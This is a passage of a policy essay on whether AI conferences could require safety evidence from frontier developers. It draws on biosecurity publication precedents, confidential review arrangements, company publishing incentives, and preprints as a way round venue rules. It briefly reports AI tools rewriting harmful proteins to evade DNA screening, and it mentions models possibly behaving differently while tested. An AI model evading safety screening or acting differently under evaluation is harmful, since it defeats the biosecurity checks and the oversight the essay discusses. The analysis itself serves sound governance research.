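AI reviewers may also be too lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3, an older open model, approved all the machine-learning proposals that experts considered sound but identified only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. An organiser could therefore change many verdicts by rewording the instructions.

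For now, organisers would be safer using AI to compare a paper with its registry entry and list any differences in the model version, tasks, attempts or threshold. A person could check each difference quickly and ask the authors to explain it. Organisers should be more cautious about letting an AI model judge a whole safety case, especially one written by that model's developer.

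## How venues handle evidence that is dangerous to publish

The evidence that best supports a safety claim, such as questions that test a model's knowledge of weapons or a record of how testers bypassed its filters, can also help an attacker. A venue that demands such evidence must decide who may see it. Biology journals have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years, usually one paper at a time.

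### Editors' biosecurity policies

In January 2003, a little over a year after someone posted anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations, journal editors, scientists and officials met in Washington. *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their joint statement that February. The signatories wanted papers to contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. But they accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that publishing a paper would do more harm than good, and should then have it changed or reject it.

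The statement allowed editors to turn down sound science on security grounds. It set no test for how much harm was too much, and it didn't explain how other researchers could get any details that an editor removed.

Editors seem to have used this power rarely. The American Society for Microbiology was already screening papers for its journals in 2002, when it received about 14,000 manuscripts. It singled out roughly 300 on pathogens and toxins that the US government controls, and sent two of them for further review. *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* (Resnik, Barner and Dinse, 2011) reports a survey of journals that received 155 replies. Of the journals that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on research that people could misuse, and 5.8% had reviewed any such research in the previous five years. The true number of risky papers may have been higher, since a journal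 with no policy can easily miss one.

Journals and researchers improvised when a paper seemed dangerous to publish. In 2005, PNAS held back a paper on the vulnerability of the US milk supply because a health official had asked it not to publish, then published it a few weeks later. In 2013, researchers reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins apparently didn't work against it. Later tests found that one did, which removed the main reason for secrecy. Someone has to be responsible for noticing when the reason for withholding information no longer applies.

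### The H5N1 dispute

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team sent theirs to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what the journals should do. In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

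The board had no power over either journal. *Science* said its response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Researchers who monitor bird flu, for example, wanted to know which genetic changes to look for. The government had no such plan. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to set up restricted access in time.

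The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to do the same for Fouchier's. Members had concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm, and they had heard new evidence that the findings could help with surveillance. The government had also just issued a policy for overseeing risky research that it funds. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included.

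The board changed its mind partly because it reassessed the risk. But its first recommendation also depended on an institution that could hold the missing details and decide who received them, and none existed. An AI venue would have the same problem if it waited for its first hazardous paper before arranging how to store and share such details.

### The arrangement between *Science* and IBBIS

By 2025 such an institution existed for at least one paper. Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders so that nobody can simply buy the genes for a dangerous toxin. On 2 October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that the screening software missed them. The team worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the software and develop patches, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page on the research.

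Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the paper's senior author, describes in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* how the team handled the risk. The team began the project in late 2023 and borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw often keep it confidential until a fix is ready. They worked confidentially with their partners for ten months and delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the patches. They posted a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024.

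The patches did not catch everything, and the team's data and code could still have helped someone evade screening. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some urged full openness so that researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint.

The team published the paper but placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work. Approved researchers sign an agreement tailored to the material,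 which includes a promise not to disclose it.

IBBIS can declassify the material once the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and for running the scheme indefinitely.

*Science* agreed to publish on these terms, with controlled access instead of full public release. As far as Horvitz knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information before. The journal doesn't have to store the files or vet the applicants, so the arrangement would also suit an AI conference whose organisers change from year to year.

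To support a safety precondition, the scheme would have to let reviewers examine the evidence before the venue accepts the paper. That would be a large change, because IBBIS decides which researchers may use the material after publication. The authors were also unusually cooperative. They had found a problem in other people's software, helped to fix it and wanted to publicize it. A company has much less reason to share files that cast doubt on its own product.

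NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar controls for the AI tools themselves. It recommends setting access to each tool by its level of risk, and argues that this would also make it easier to oversee how people use the tools. Venues could borrow the risk tiers, but they would still need someone to judge the evidence in each paper.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

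Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks its researchers found with an AI model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and the company explained both publicly.

Anthropic was more careful that November with results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. On 16 November it shared them privately with several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of academic and industry researchers, according to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic published the results on 30 November. CIRG reported the same day that, against the current standards, the new attack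 would need vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach.

The companies kept a further set of findings secret. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

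No journal or conference took part in that decision, and a submission rule would not have changed that, because neither company was asking a venue to publish anything. Going to the government first was also sensible, because officials, unlike peer reviewers, can push banks and ministries to replace their encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three days before the companies' statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards.

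But the secrecy caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the flaws weakened them or broke them completely. Without those details, speculation grew increasingly dire. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worried that panic would lead to a rushed, expensive migration that could take down important systems. Even an official warning can give clues, and one engineer had already tried to infer the secret from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance.

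Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that commentators should have let the cryptographers finish before speculating. That argument is strongest for the lattice results, which Knodel was discussing, because the public waited only two weeks and then got the papers and an outside assessment together. For the secret findings, people still have to trust the companies and the government. Independent reviewers could have confirmed the reassuring parts of the statement without revealing the methods.

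### What confidential review needs

A venue would first need a host that companies trust with their files and readers trust to be independent. IBBIS is the host for one biology paper. For AI, a government institute that already tests models would have secure computers and suitable staff, but some companies might hesitate to give a regulator's colleagues evidence against themselves. A university or non-profit would avoid that problem but would have to pay for security. In either case, reviewers should examine the most dangerous material on the host's machines rather than their own laptops.

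The legal agreement should forbid reviewers from revealing test questions or methods, but let them say publicly that the evidence doesn't support the claim. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the December findings are sworn to secrecy, and that anyone who spoke out would risk being cut off from further information. A reviewer in that position may be reluctant to criticise. The company could check the reviewers' summary for hazardous details, with the host settling disputes, but should not be able to veto the conclusion.

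Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. Alexanian, the second author of the *Science* paper, works for IBBIS, which also received the endowment. That may be harmless for vetting other researchers' requests, but it would be a poor way to choose judges for the paper itself. After the H5N1 vote, Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, complained that some experts who had briefed the board ran laboratories doing the same kind of work. The person who announced CIRG works at Anthropic, although he described the group as independent. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found that its website listed 21 members serving in a personal capacity but did not specify how the group chose what to review or how it would publish its findings.

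Venues should publish such rules before they have a case. Knodel points out that news of CIRG fed the rumours CIRG was meant to calm. A conference could cause the same alarm if it set up a panel in a hurry or marked a single paper as "under confidential review". If a few papers went to the panel every year, people would read less into each referral.

An endowment like the one for IBBIS can keep an archive running, but each new paper costs money to review. Payment should not depend on the verdict, so companies could pay the host a fixed fee in advance, and the host could choose and pay the reviewers.

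CIRG's assessment is a good template for the public summary. In about a page and a half, it covers what Anthropic claimed, which systems the attack does and doesn't affect, how uncertain the future is, and what users should do. A summary of a confidential weapons test could give the model version, the number of questions, the score, the threshold, and the reviewers' doubts, while leaving out the questions themselves.

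### How many papers a panel could handle

The number of papers needing this treatment might be small. If NeurIPS had sent papers for further review at the rate the microbiology journals did in 2002, it would have sent about four in 2026. A venue with a safety precondition would probably send more, because it would be asking authors for the evidence that is most likely to be dangerous.

The panel proposed for NeurIPS would take up to five papers and spend 40 to 60 hours on each. In 2026, reviewers had about 12 weeks between the submission deadline and the release of reviews. Over that period, five papers would take each of the panel's seven members two to four hours a week, which is reasonable for a volunteer. Fifty papers would take each member 24 to 36 hours a week, so the conference would need paid staff or about 50 qualified volunteers who have no conflicts of interest and are willing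 to sign the agreement.

Some evidence is quick to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours. A subtler improvement takes more work to verify, because an expert may have to confirm that the theorem is the right one even when a computer has checked the proof. Similarly, with safety evidence, rerunning a hacking test is easier than judging whether its threshold is appropriate.

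A panel could save the most time by reviewing tests instead of papers. Suppose a government institute maintains a confidential set of virology questions. Specialists could examine the questions, scoring and threshold once, and every company that used the set could cite their verdict. For each new paper, the host would only need to confirm which version of the test the company ran, on which model, and with what result. Ordinary reviewers could do the rest of the review from the public summary.

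The same host could keep sealed test plans. A company would deposit its plan before testing and publish a hash, a short string computed from the file. Any change to the file would almost certainly change the hash, so the host could later confirm that the plan was the original without showing it to anyone else.

With shared tests and one host for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, reviewing a few dozen papers a year seems feasible, but several hundred does not, at least while people do most of the work. Safety cases would still take the longest to review because each makes a different argument about a different product, so a panel can reuse little of its previous verdict. They would suit a journal with rolling deadlines better.

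## How much frontier AI companies depend on reviewed publication

A doctoral student can lose a job offer because NeurIPS rejected their paper. Rejection harms a company much less, because the company can still sell the model described in the paper. Rejection therefore puts pressure on a frontier developer only if the developer wants something that acceptance brings, such as recruits, prestige or credibility. Some developers want these things from a conference much more than others do.

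### What each company publishes

Google still sends a lot of work to conferences. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) counts over 175 accepted papers, about 3% of the 5,290 that NeurIPS (2025) reports in total. Many are on subjects far from frontier AI, such as optimisation theory and chess puzzles, but others are closer to it, including one on training language models with less communication between computers.

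NVIDIA, which designs AI chips and releases its own models, had 74 papers accepted at ICML 2026, according to its *How Open Models Are Driving AI Research* (2026). That is about 1% of the total. Besthub.dev's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* lists Microsoft with 15 papers chosen for talks at ICLR 2026 and Meta with 14, just ahead of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 13.

Companies tend to advertise these counts when they are high. The best figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are older. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It divided credit by author, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

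| Institution | Papers, adjusted for authorship | Citations, to the nearest thousand | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (with Google) | 969 | 69,000 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 12,000 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 13,000 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 18,000 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,000 | 131 |
| Stanford, for comparison | 828 | 20,000 | 24 |

Strauss and colleagues included research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, so not all of these are conference papers. They left out system cards and probably undercounted Meta because they didn't collect papers from its site. Even with the website posts included, OpenAI and Anthropic each produced the equivalent of about one paper a month, while Google DeepMind produced about fifteen.

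Company work also makes up a smaller share of conference papers than it used to. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell noticeably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with funding from large technology companies fell similarly, to 9% in 2022. It suggests that companies may have turned to preprints or cut costs.

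The five conferences published 3,620 papers in 2018 and 12,026 in 2024, so the companies' share could have fallen even if they published more papers each year. But Strauss and colleagues saw some evidence that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

Chinese companies often work closely with universities. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 544 papers at leading conferences that Alibaba wrote with universities and 203 that Tencent did, compared with 98 for Meta and 57 for Google. According to *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops some of the best-known open models, led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025. A Chinese developer that wants foreign researchers to trust and build on its models has good reason to value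 such recognition. DeepSeek put R1 through review at *Nature*, which fits this pattern.

### What companies disclose without a venue

System cards, which matter most for safety, are mostly missing from these counts. Each company decides what to put in them and when to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, but took three weeks after the release to publish a simplified six-page card. No conference could have penalised Google for the delay, because Google hadn't submitted the card to one.

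*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured what companies disclose under these conditions by scoring 13 of them on 100 questions about topics such as training data, risk tests and how customers use the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
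| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Part of the fall may have happened because Wan and colleagues changed the questions and added new companies. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025, even though it remained one of the top scorers. Meta's score dropped by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

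Most companies reported some safety tests, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Reviewers would want to know this because a model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

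The best-known American developers all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If that is right, a conference label such as "none supplied" might influence them more than a label for complete evidence.

Outsiders with no power over companies can also persuade them to disclose information. For the 2024 index, companies prepared their own reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. A year later, Wan and colleagues had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A venue that can reject papers has more leverage, but only over companies that submit them.

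### Reasons to publish

Recruitment gives companies a strong reason to attend conferences. Google and Amazon were both top-level ("Diamond") sponsors of NeurIPS 2025. Google had a booth there, and Amazon's entry in the list of exhibitors advertised its ability to attract some of the brightest minds in the field. But a company can meet job candidates at a booth without submitting a paper. Organisers who wanted to use recruitment as leverage would have to refuse companies' sponsorship as well as their papers, and so give up the money.

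Papers matter more directly to the researchers who write them. Praas and colleagues point out that many leading authors hold posts at both a university and a company, and Strauss and colleagues describe constant movement between the two. A researcher who may want a professorship later needs work that outsiders can read. System cards are less useful because they have dozens or hundreds of contributors, and an outsider can't easily tell who did what.

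Companies also want scientific credit, and publication has brought Google a lot of it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. More than two million researchers have used the model, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that a company can get credit for its research with much less help from conferences. Each has far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the six American universities that Strauss and colleagues tracked. Researchers evidently cite Anthropic's work wherever it appears, since OpenAlex, the large research database the team used, contained no Anthropic papers, and the team had to collect them from the company's website.

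Publishing can also help sell a product. NVIDIA advertises that 145 papers at ICML 2026 cite its Nemotron models and datasets as a foundation. NVIDIA benefits from those papers even if others wrote most of them, so a rule on its own submissions would do little to weaken this motive.

The case that companies need peer review to persuade regulators is weaker, because neither California nor the EU asks whether a conference has accepted a developer's safety evidence. A regulator could give reviewed results more weight, and companies would then have a much better reason to submit them.

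### Reasons to hold work back

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing.

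Competition seems to have been the main motive. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher told the newspaper. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that a former researcher said the company had come to care more about products and less about publishing for the public good.

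Researchers also said the company worried about how it looked. Sherwood News's summary says that it held back work showing that its own models performed poorly, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, a paper with an alarming safety result might need approval from Google's internal reviewers before it could be submitted to a conference. A precondition that forced authors to report such results could give a cautious manager another reason not to let the paper be submitted.

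According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind disputed the overall picture, replying that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that telling researchers early what they can publish prevents wasted effort. All these accounts come from one newspaper investigation with unnamed sources, so they are better evidence that the rules became stricter than of how often the company suppressed a result. Strauss and colleagues noticed a fall in Google DeepMind's output, which is consistent with stricter rules, though they also link it to the company's shift from pure research to building its Gemini models.

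OpenAI has moved further from its original position. At its founding in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Its fall in the transparency index suggests that it now feels much less obliged to disclose.

Slow review is another deterrent. A Google paper held for six months and then submitted to NeurIPS would wait about another 20 weeks for a decision. It would appear almost a year after the researchers finished it, and by then the company might have replaced the model. Strauss and colleagues also cite legal risk, because detailed records of how a product behaves can help people sue its maker.

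These pressures probably affect which papers companies submit. Coakley and colleagues found that company papers used to document their methods less fully than academic papers, but since 2018 have more often documented them better. They suggest that the company papers still reaching conferences may be essentially academic research, whose code and data no longer give the company an advantage. Such papers could easily meet a disclosure rule, but a safety disclosure would matter least for them.

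### *Nature* and AlphaFold 3

On 8 May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins interact with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The journal normally expects authors to share the code behind their results, but it accepted this paper without it. Readers instead got a written outline of the algorithms and a website where they could run a limited number of predictions a day.

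More than a thousand scientists signed a protest letter arguing that they could not properly test or build on the work. In an editorial later that month, *Nature* explained that the private sector funds most of the world's research and development and that much of it never appears in a journal. The editors wanted companies to keep submitting their work for peer review.

Within days of the protest, Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It released the code on 11 November for non-commercial use, and academics could request the model's weights. The company evidently cared what biologists thought of it, perhaps because it hoped they would use the model.

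*Nature* had the most power before acceptance, when it could have required the code, but it chose not to. Its reasoning has some merit, since a partly documented paper is more useful than none. But an editor could use the same argument to excuse any company that refuses to supply safety evidence, and would be more tempted to do so for an important company. A rule with published grounds for exceptions, like the ICMJE's for late registration, would at least require editors to explain any exception publicly.

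### Proofs that did not wait for a journal

Companies depend even less on venues when other people can check a result themselves. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

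On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that settled how fast computers can multiply very large matrices. Andreas Maier describes it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The same day OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The disproof also passed the checks of Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Anthropic had a proof of its own confirmed within a day, whereas NeurIPS authors waited 20 weeks for a decision. A journal may still publish these results, but if it refused, mathematicians would have little reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked.

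Safety evidence is much harder to confirm in this way. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but no program can check that 40 hacking tasks resemble real attacks, or that a model behaved normally while its developer was testing it. A company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims will still need people to examine them. But they could work for a government institute or an auditor, and the company may prefer them to conference reviewers if they answer sooner and keep its files private.

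### How much power authors have

In March 2026 authors made NeurIPS back down over a rule on sanctioned institutions. The conference had added the rule to its handbook on 23 March, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). Earlier restrictions covered only organisations on the US Treasury's list of "Specially Designated Nationals", which the Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. Baptista reported for Reuters that the new wording extended them to any entity under US sanctions. This would have shut out companies including Huawei and SenseTime, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

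Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned and that the China Computer Federation called for disengaging from NeurIPS unless the conference changed its sanctions rule. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop funding members' trips to NeurIPS and would support domestic conferences, or foreign ones that respected Chinese academics. It also planned to stop counting NeurIPS papers when it evaluated researchers. NeurIPS reversed the rule later that day.

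The organisers blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, so they might have corrected the rule anyway, and a mistake is easier to drop than a policy people believe in. Not all the pressure came from China, either. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that researchers complained on social media about unfairness and academic freedom. Still, NeurIPS gave way after four days, and The Wire China found that the backlash was still spreading through Chinese universities in April.

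The strongest threats came from bodies that fund and judge academics, while Huawei and SenseTime could do little more than stay away themselves. A NeurIPS paper is valuable to a Chinese professor partly because evaluators count it, and they can stop doing so. If organisers based a safety rule on American law without consulting these bodies, Chinese researchers could reasonably see it as another American condition and submit their work elsewhere.

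Companies also have less visible influence over conferences. They sponsor them, and the NeurIPS organising committee for 2026 includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta. These employees wouldn't necessarily block a safety rule, and some might be its best advocates. But the organisers would be drafting conditions for their colleagues' employers, so they should disclose who took part in the drafting.

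### Whom a rule would bind

A rule would affect academics most, because their careers depend on accepted papers and they write much of the research it would cover. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?*. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the six universities had 795 papers on safety and reliability, about twice as many as the five companies. But academics usually have the least control over how a frontier model is trained, tested or released.

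Researchers inside companies want to publish, but their employer decides what they can submit and which tests to pay for. A venue's rule could help them persuade their managers. For example, a safety researcher who wants a test plan filed before training could tell a manager that NeurIPS would reject the team's paper without one. This would work best at Google DeepMind, which has many researchers who expect to publish, and at Chinese companies that work closely with universities. At OpenAI or Anthropic, a manager could more easily answer that the company will put the work on its website.

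Safety preconditions would constrain frontier AI companies least, especially in decisions about their most capable models. None of them needs a conference's approval to release a model, and an embarrassing disclosure could harm a company far more than a rejected paper would. Google has the most conference papers at stake, but it could keep submitting work on optimisation and chess while reporting Gemini's safety tests only in a model card.

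Joint papers make it hard to penalize a company without also penalizing its co-authors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65% of papers on language technology had a company author, but only 2.68% had only company authors. About nine in ten company papers therefore also had an outside author, typically from a university. If a conference banned everyone on a paper because the company had hidden a test result, it could damage a student's career while the company lost one publication.

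Organisers could limit this harm by asking for detailed safety evidence only when a developer writes about its own frontier model, and by making one named company employee responsible for that evidence. The rule would then cover few papers, and the company could avoid it by not submitting them. It would be most likely to work with developers that want outside approval for a particular model, as DeepSeek did, and with those whose researchers would leave if they could not publish.

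## Preprints and other ways round a venue's rule

A company that wants a NeurIPS paper can post the work as a preprint on arXiv before submitting it, which is free and much faster than peer review. By the time reviewers read the paper, other researchers may have read the method, cited it and used it in their own models. A rejection months later withholds the conference's approval but can't undo any of that.

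A preprint completely defeats a venue's rule if the rule is meant to stop a dangerous method from spreading. A rule meant to get developers to run tests and report them fails only for authors who are content with a preprint.

### How much work is online before review

Wang (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, searched arXiv for the titles of papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Authors had posted 948 of them, about a fifth of all submissions, before they learned the conference's decision. These made up 82% of the submissions that Wang found on arXiv. The true numbers were probably higher, because a title search misses papers that authors later renamed.

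More recent figures come from the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which include EMNLP. In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) checked 46,923 papers published at ACL venues from 2019 to 2025. They counted a paper as an early preprint only if it was on arXiv before the submission deadline, a stricter test than Wang's. Early preprints made up 19.9% of papers in 2023, 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. In 2025 the share was 52.2% for the 50 institutions with the most papers and 35.8% for those ranked below 250th.

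Papers that authors posted and never submitted are missing from both studies. For a safety rule those could matter most.

Reviewers may reward early posting. Among accepted papers from the top 50 institutions, those with a preprint scored an average of 3.25 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for those without. The difference may arise because better papers are finished sooner, but organisers who want authors to hold papers back could be working against an incentive to post early.

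Preprints also reveal who wrote a paper. Pranav and colleagues cite a survey in which over a third of reviewers had searched online for papers they were reviewing. This weakens anonymous review, but it could help enforce a safety rule, because a reviewer who knows a paper comes from a frontier company can look up the model's system card.

### Six ways round a rule

Authors can avoid a safety precondition in at least six ways, and most would leave some public trace.

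| What authors do | What organisers could look for |
|---|---|
| Post only a preprint | Frontier papers on arXiv that never reach a participating venue |
| Move to a laxer venue | The same authors and a similar abstract in another conference's proceedings |
| Describe the model as below the threshold | A model size and amount of training data that imply more computation |
| Drop the safety claim | An earlier preprint or a system card that makes the claim |
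| Split the paper | Several papers about the same model with overlapping authors |
| Publish on the company's site | Technical reports with no matching submission |

When a company releases a paper only as a preprint or on its own site, organisers have no submission to reject. They could count such papers each year and publish the totals by company, which might embarrass a developer that advertises its conference papers. Papers that move to another venue are harder to trace, and Nishi and colleagues could not find later versions of most of the flagged papers they looked for.

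Organisers can sometimes use arithmetic to check a claim about whether a model reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations if trained on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 if trained on 20 trillion. A company could prevent the calculation by leaving out either number, so the venue would have to require both, or ask whether the company had notified the European Commission about the model.

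Deleting a safety claim can be legitimate, since Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to weaken claims they can't support. It becomes a problem when an author leaves the claim that a model is safe to release out of the conference paper but keeps it in the preprint. Since arXiv keeps earlier versions of a paper, organisers could ask authors to confirm that no public version contains a stronger safety claim than the submission.

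Researchers already often split one study into several papers for other reasons, and Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has seen more of these "salami papers". A frontier developer could describe its training method in one paper and the model's mathematics scores in another, and publish the hacking tests only on its website. A venue could make authors list all papers and reports on the same model, including those under review elsewhere.

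### Journals that refused work already made public

Medical journals once strongly discouraged early publication. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), announced that the journal would publish only articles that had not appeared elsewhere, including in the press. According to *The scientific journal, beyond experts*, critics had attacked him for refusing a report that *Medical World News* had printed first. Other journals adopted the policy, which became known as the Ingelfinger rule.

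When preprint servers arrived, the NEJM's editors decided not to exempt preprints from the Ingelfinger rule. Bioethics Today's *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule* explains that the editors expected preprints to bypass rigorous review and spread biased, mistaken or even fraudulent findings. They also worried that patients might misunderstand a preprint and stop taking their medicine.

In January 2019 the editors of four orthopaedic journals jointly announced that they would refuse clinical research already posted as a preprint (Leopold, Haddad and colleagues, 2019, *Editorial*). An author who had posted early couldn't get round the rule by submitting to another of the four.

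They were in a small minority. *Assessment of Preprint Policies of Top-Ranked Clinical Journals* found that 86 of 100 journals allowed preprints, 13 decided case by case and one prohibited them. The NEJM itself now accepts manuscripts that have been posted on non-profit preprint servers and asks authors to disclose the preprint, according to Sherpa Romeo's *New England Journal of Medicine* (2010), a database entry last updated in May 2024. ICMJE's *Overlapping Publications* says only that a preprint may affect a journal's interest in a paper, and that journals should state their policies clearly.

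It is hard to tell how many researchers kept quiet because of the Ingelfinger rule, since findings that nobody announced leave little trace. The threat of rejection was at least credible while the leading journals agreed on the rule and authors had few other ways to reach doctors. Frontier AI companies have many other ways to reach their readers.

An AI conference that copied the rule would also wrongly reject papers from companies that had published an urgent warning about their model or the transparency report California requires by the time of release. Organisers could exempt both kinds of disclosure, but at ACL's 2025 rate they would still have to reject almost half of the papers they now publish, or persuade the authors to wait.

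### The ACL's ban on early posting

The ACL tried a narrower restriction. Its *Submission, Review and Citation Policy*, which applied to deadlines from January 2018, barred authors from posting or updating a preprint under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until the decision, on penalty of rejection. The aim was fair review, because reviewers who know who wrote a paper tend to favour well-known researchers and institutions.

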